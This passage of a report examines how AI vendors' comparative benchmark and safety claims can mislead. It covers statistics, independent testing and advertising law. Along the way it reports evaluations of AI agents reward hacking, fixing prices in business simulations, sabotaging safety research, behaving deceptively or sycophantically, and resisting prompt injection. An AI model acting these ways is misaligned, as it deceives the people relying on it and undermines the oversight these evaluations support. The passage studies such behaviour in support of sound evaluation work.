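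Comparing rivals is harder still, because a vendor can inspect the internal states of its own closed model but not a competitor's. Outside testers can have unequal access too. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research, and whether the models could tell tests from real use. The researchers had the full written reasoning only for the Claude models, so they had a better chance of noticing suspicious thoughts in Claude than in GPT-5.

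A vendor can also train its model for a test it later uses in a comparison. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to improve models' scores on several public safety benchmarks at once. The best methods reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The models also improved on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, so training for a test can make a model safer in general. But if A's vendor trained for this test and B's vendor trained for a different one, A's lead on this test will overstate its advantage on others. A fair comparison needs a test that neither vendor has trained for.

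Even a safety test run by outsiders can lose some of its value once the developer learns the result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of OpenAI's model, tested without its usual separate filters. In one test, this variant rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. Finding and fixing such problems is a good reason to test before release, and variants with the full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout. But the perfect score on the second attempt is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to similar requests than a perfect score on the first attempt would have been.

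### Safety claims in 2026

*GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) quotes OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, which called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The alignment claim compares the model with every competitor, so supporting it requires failure rates from the same tests for both OpenAI's and its competitors' models.

Anthropic's system cards, the long reports that accompany its models, tend to make narrower comparisons. The summary for Opus 5.5 mostly compares the model's safety with that of other Claude models. Anthropic says one small decline, on election integrity, was within the margin of error. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called a test of influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people.

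In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan made the test, and a vendor has a harder time tilting a test written by outsiders. But to judge whether the lead could be chance, a reader would still need to know how many attacks were tried against Mythos 5 and the runner-up, and how many succeeded.

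Gray Swan started publishing a comparison of vendors' models in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent fools the scoring system instead of doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, even if only the 25 scenarios are treated as independent observations.

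The order of the leading models is much less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest failure rates. The two published percentages are consistent with 250 runs per model. If each model had 250 runs, Astra failed twice, its true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, and the test could not reliably distinguish it from a model that failed five times.

Neuronfeed describes Claude Fable 5 as a step backward in alignment, partly because it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations run by Andon Labs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With samples this small, the difference has a *p*-value of 0.10 under Fisher's test. The simulations are good evidence that Fable 5 will fix prices in such a setting, but only weak evidence that it does so more often than its predecessor.

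### TASTE

*TASTE*, which Anthropic researchers published in August 2026, is a developer's comparison with fuller details. It measures whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, not whether the models are safe. This ability matters if developers want AI to do such research. Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored one at least two points higher on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

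Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first of 19 models, with 60% and a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. Baig and colleagues say that Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and that every other model was within chance error of 50%.

Choosing the best of 19 results weakens the evidence further. If all 19 models were guessing, with independent standard errors of 5.2 points, the highest score would be just under 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, which suggests some real ability. But it was the only one of five models to improve with effort in both versions of the test, so luck could have contributed to that too.

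The 92 pairs are not independent either, because they involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. The researchers set the limit of ten because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. One unusual opinion about a single proposal can therefore change several results, so the real interval is probably wider than 50% to 70%. Even with independent pairs, a test would need about 190 of them to reliably distinguish a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

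Human experts scored an estimated 77%, based on how often other researchers agreed with the chosen answers on 85 pairs. The interval is about 67% to 85%, so the experts' lead over Fable 5 is better supported than Fable 5's lead over guessing. But people from the same small group also supplied the correct answers, so a model's disagreement with them might reflect poor judgment or a different view of which research matters.

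Baig and colleagues found that several models newer than Fable 5, including Anthropic's own Opus 5, scored within chance error of 50%. This is consistent with luck having inflated Fable 5's score, but the newer models could also be worse at this task. Anthropic, as the vendor, could truthfully have advertised first place among 19 models on a safety research test, even though the evidence would hardly rule out chance.

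### Whether developers rely on published safety tests

Li and colleagues interviewed people who had built safety benchmarks, partly so that others could compare models and hold developers accountable. Yet those working in industry said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on attempts to break the system, records of real use and user feedback, which they could keep up to date. One suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign, and another worried that the results give developers a false sense of safety.

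Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that developers would soon train on any prompt he made public, so he gave each of his datasets an expiry date. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because updating was expensive or they had little reason to do it. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used it.

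Accounts from five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, cannot show how common these practices are. Even if the five were a random sample, the confidence interval for the share of makers who do not update their benchmarks would run from 38% to 96%. But based on these accounts, a buyer could usefully ask a vendor that advertises its score on a public safety test whether it used that test to decide if the system was safe enough to release.

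## Independent testing and advertising law

A buyer choosing between A and B would need to trust the vendors less if somebody else tested both systems on cases like the buyer's. Researchers have done this for England's diabetic eye screening programme, in which National Health Service (NHS) staff check photographs of patients' retinas for damage that can cause blindness. The programme produces over 12 million images a year, and several companies sell AI systems that could do part of the checking.

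### The eye-screening evaluation

For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies that had, or might have, European approval for such a system. The companies had 15 months to submit their software, and eight took part.

The researchers included every consecutive screening visit with images in North East London during 2021 and 2022, a total of 202,886 visits by 126,365 people and about 1.2 million images. No vendor had used these images for training. The vendors installed their software on the researchers' secure server and never saw the human grades. The researchers treated the final grade from up to three trained human graders as the correct answer for each visit.

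Rudnicka and colleagues set the size of the test in advance at 200,000 visits, the number they calculated they would need for precise results on the rarest serious condition, proliferative retinopathy, in each of the area's three main ethnic groups. Even that many visits included only 1,978 with the condition.

The published results name every vendor's system. "Referable" disease is damage serious enough for a hospital referral.

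| System | Referable disease flagged | Visits without referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | All visits left for human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 97.1% | 28.3% |
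| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

The confidence intervals for referable disease extend no more than half a point either way, so very little of the difference between systems in this table is due to chance. No system is best on every measure, but a buyer can still rule some out. At the settings tested, EyeArt caught more referable disease than DRISTi and Eyecheckup AI with fewer false alarms, and Remidio did the same against Retmarker. The choice between NEC and EyeArt depends on how the buyer weighs missed cases against the work of checking more visits. NEC caught about 120 more referable cases, but left 50,000 more visits for people to check.

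The programme requires human graders to catch more than 85% of referable disease and to clear more than 80% of people without it. Remidio was the only system to meet both standards. Rudnicka and colleagues argue that the second standard matters less here because the AI would only decide which images a person looks at, and that person would correct its false alarms.

They also conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as the first human grader on the more serious grades of disease. That comparison favors the software because it credits a system for flagging a visit for any reason, including a technical failure, but credits a human only for calling the disease referable. If humans are also credited for noticing any disease, they caught 98.4% of proliferative cases, and only three of the eight systems did better.

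The absence of 17 invited companies is a bigger limitation. According to the study's *Supplementary appendix* (2025), the reasons companies gave for withdrawing included doubt that their system would do well on the London images. The systems from the eight remaining companies may therefore be better than the market as a whole. Publishing the full list of invited companies at least lets buyers ask the others why they didn't take part.

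Naming the vendors was a deliberate change from earlier practice. *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 American study of seven eye-screening systems. The systems detected between 51.0% and 85.9% of referable disease, and these results were worse than the vendors' own. The vendors had asked for anonymity, so buyers could not tell which system caught only half the cases. Cleland and colleagues recommend admitting only companies that agree beforehand to be named in the published results. Four of them also worked on the London study, so they are partly recommending their own method, but the American study supports their argument.

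### Tests under shared rules

Database companies solved part of this problem through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which a group of them founded in 1988 after years of speed claims that nobody could compare. A vendor still runs the TPC's test on its own product, but a certified auditor must approve the result before publication. The vendor must also publish a full description of the setup and its price, and competitors then have 60 days to challenge the result.

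MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, works in a similar way for AI hardware. It measures how fast a computer system trains or runs an AI model. In its "closed" division, everyone must use an equivalent model, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and supporting software. The companies that submit results inspect one another's code and can object before publication.

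Under rules like these, A's vendor would run A and B's vendor would run B, with the same questions and limits, so neither could win by setting up its rival badly. Each could also inspect the other's logs, and competitors have the skill and motive to find each other's tricks. But they have little reason to object to a practice that helps all of them, such as training for the test. The TPC faced this kind of problem in the early 1990s, when critics accused Oracle of adding a database feature mainly to raise its score. The TPC then banned features that exist only for the benchmark.

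Organizations independent of the manufacturers run car crash tests. Euro NCAP, a European safety organization, has rated new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Euro NCAP has since made its tests harder several times, and it warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. In the United States, a government agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes in a comparison with AI.

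Carmakers can also design a car to do well on a particular crash test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a test in 2012 in which the driver's front corner hits a barrier. In 2016 it crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side into the same barrier on the passenger's side, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. The original ratings were accurate and independent, but buyers who assumed they applied to the whole car were wrong. For the same reason, an outside tester of AI systems needs some tests that vendors cannot predict.

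### A government comparison

The US government has compared AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) concludes that this Chinese open-weight model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. In DeepSeek's own results, the model had matched models about two months old.

CAISI avoided several problems common in vendors' tables. It chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that were not public. It ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings and gave the models the same agent software and budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond to check for mistakes in its setup.

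| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
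| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall rating, with 95% interval | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams. Like the model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it estimates both ability and difficulty from the same scores. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds on a typical task, even though DeepSeek scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks.

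The weighting explains part of this. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, so the single cybersecurity benchmark counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine scores and by 7.7 when the areas are weighted equally. CAISI's choice is reasonable, because the mathematics tests are similar to one another and every model scored close to the maximum. But this weighting makes the overall result depend heavily on the cybersecurity score, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from only some of the tasks.

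The intervals for the overall ratings show, for example, that DeepSeek's 51-point lead over the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance. But CAISI gives no intervals for the individual benchmarks or for the eight-month lag that leads the report. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human exam data for which statisticians developed the method. An exam may have thousands of candidates, whereas CAISI's estimate of the lag used 35 models.

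The US government doesn't sell any of these models, but it wants American ones to win. When CAISI published an earlier comparison in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) quotes him and says that a presidential plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and that CAISI's work is meant to advance American leadership in AI.

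The 2026 report shows some signs of this interest. One chart compares DeepSeek's self-reported results with only those CAISI benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged, although the report also includes the full table. But CAISI found that DeepSeek cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that did not favor the American side. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks but not PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, on which DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points.

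A government can also stop its testers from publishing, so buyers can't rely on them for comparisons. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models' capabilities. NIST still published a joint British and American assessment in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with 95% intervals on its chart. But ABC News reports that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

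### What independence requires of private evaluators

Private testing organizations depend on money and access, and AI companies control much of both. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve testing and research organizations, published an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. In its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum asks that no leading AI company own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it. It also asks that the evaluator have full editorial control, disclose its conflicts of interest, refuse any payment that depends on its findings, and be open about its methods, its access and the terms of its work.

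An evaluator can meet these conditions while taking a fee from the company it tests. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese organization Concordia AI published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a safety evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek. According to the report, Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, the two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Those terms stop a company from buying a particular result or suppressing a bad one, but the evaluator still wants to be hired again.

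Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes about science and technology, thinks the forum's members are much too close to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces their funding to a small group of wealthy donors and charities, and their staff to AI companies. For example, Guidelight's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

The forum has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman's second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and a competitor's ownership of an evaluator must be disclosed but is not expressly forbidden. An evaluator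 may also soften a report for fear of losing access next time, which no disclosure form can reveal.

Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A standard could require evaluators to disclose jobs and job offers from the past two years, and donors to disclose their holdings. Banning everyone who has worked for an AI company would be harder to justify, because many people who know how to test these systems learned to do it at one. Access is mainly a concern for tests before release. Once a product is on sale, an evaluator can buy it and, if the contract allows, test it.

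The companies also usually choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The industry would still have a say in how much testing happened, and the Forum's own report recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate".

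### Cost and delay

The London researchers collected their last image in December 2022 and published in November 2025. A chatbot that was new at the start of such a study would be long out of date by the end. CAISI worked much faster, but its work was also soon out of date, because Concordia was already testing a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that autumn.

Cleland and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison whenever a new system or version appears. Most of the cost and delay comes from building the test, and the London team already has the images, the human grades and the server. Adding a ninth system should therefore take far less time than testing the first eight, although the test would have to stay secret from vendors and any change in the way graders work would require new grades.

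A large buyer can often justify the expense of independent testing. Earlier research estimated that automated eye screening could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year. A company buying support software has much less at stake. It could instead ask suppliers for relevant benchmark results and run pilots with several of them on its own data, as the law firm Reed Smith advises in its note *AI Validity Frameworks*.

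Testing every model before release would raise more difficulties. CAISI's total budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. *China Thwarts Meta's Agentic Ambition* (2026), an issue of the AI newsletter The Batch, objects that compulsory government tests would slow American developers down and could help them shut out open-source competitors. These objections apply much less to a comparison like the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not delay any launch.

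### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Some software contracts forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who published database comparisons in the 1980s. After Oracle's product did badly in them, Oracle began to forbid such publication in its licence, and other software companies followed. AI buyers face the same problem. For example, a hosting company's terms kept Iterate.ai from naming that company in its results.

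A ban of this kind can bias the published test results as well as reduce their number. If a vendor can give or refuse permission after seeing the results, most of the published ones will be those it likes. The same selection inflates launch tables, but here the vendor also controls whether other people's tests are published.

US law partly limits contract terms that stop customers from publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a notice that forbade customers to publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent, because the wording was deceptive. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that prevent individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments of what they buy. It is less clear how much the act protects a company or research institute that tests a product under a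 business contract.

Amazon's cloud computing terms are fairer. Customers may publish benchmarks of its services if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. In return, Amazon may test the customer's products and publish those results. If A's vendor used the same term, B's vendor could check A's lead without asking permission.

### The duty to have evidence

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. It has long required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as "tests show", the company must have at least that much. The rule covers implied claims as well as explicit ones. For example, "85% against 80%" on a page for business customers could imply that A will do better on their questions, and accurate scores on the 200 questions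 A's vendor used might not be enough to support that claim.

The FTC applied this rule to an AI product in 2025. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively. The final order, issued in August, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

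The 98% figure may have been accurate for some kinds of text, so this case is also about the choice of questions. The size of the independent test hardly mattered, because a tool that is right 98% of the time has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting five or fewer texts right out of ten. A false 5-point lead over a competitor is much harder to expose, because a regulator would need hundreds of questions to disprove it. Workado settled, so no court tested the FTC's evidence.

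### Lawsuits by competitors

A vendor whose product looks bad in a rival's advertisement can sue under the Lanham Act, the main US federal law on trademarks and false advertising, but it normally has to prove that the advertisement's claim is false or misleading. If the advertisement says only "A is more accurate than B", B's vendor can't win by showing that A's vendor has weak evidence.

The rule is different if the advertisement says that tests prove the claim. B's vendor then only has to show that the tests don't prove it, either because they are unreliable or because they measured something else. The leading example is *Castrol v. Quaker State*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1992. Quaker State had advertised that tests proved its motor oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that the oil reached parts of the engine faster, but they showed no reduction in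 wear, so they did not establish better protection.

Suppose A's vendor advertises "Tests prove A is more accurate than B" based on its 200 questions. B's vendor could argue that a 20 to 10 split of the discordant items, with a *p*-value of 0.10, does not prove this, and that all the questions came from A's customers. It would not have to show that B is as good as A. A court need not treat 0.05 as a legal threshold, but A's vendor would have to defend a claim of proof with a result whose confidence interval includes zero difference.

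American courts generally treat a slogan such as "the world's most intelligent model" as opinion that no reasonable buyer takes literally, though a chart of scores beside it could turn it into a factual claim. A vendor that gives numbers is therefore easier to sue than one that gives none, which unfortunately encourages vendors to keep their claims vague.

Publishing the comparison as research can also protect a vendor. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug company sued over a journal article that favoured a competitor's product, complaining that the article left out important data. The competitor had paid for the research, and the article disclosed this. The same appeals court held that scientific conclusions on an unsettled question could not support the suit when the article accurately described its data and methods, and that other scientists should judge them instead. An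 AI vendor might try the same defence for a technical paper, but it would be a poor fit for a launch page that presents a contested result as settled.

### Comparative advertising in the European Union

European Union law sets conditions for any advertisement that identifies a competitor or its products. Under Directive 2006/114/EC, the advertisement must not mislead. It must compare products that meet the same needs, and do so objectively on one or more features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". Accuracy on support questions is relevant to a buyer of support software, but testing it on 200 questions from A's own customers may not make it representative.

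The EU's requirement that a comparison be verifiable goes further than the American rules, which require a company to have evidence but generally not to show it to customers. In a 2006 case between the supermarket chains Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertisement can leave out details of the comparison if it tells readers where and how they can easily find them, so that they can check the claim or have someone check it for them. National courts can also order an advertiser to produce its evidence, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

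A vendor that publishes two averages and keeps everything else secret could have trouble meeting that standard. Its case would be much stronger if it also published the item-by-item results, the setup and a description of the questions, most of which it already has when it writes its announcement.
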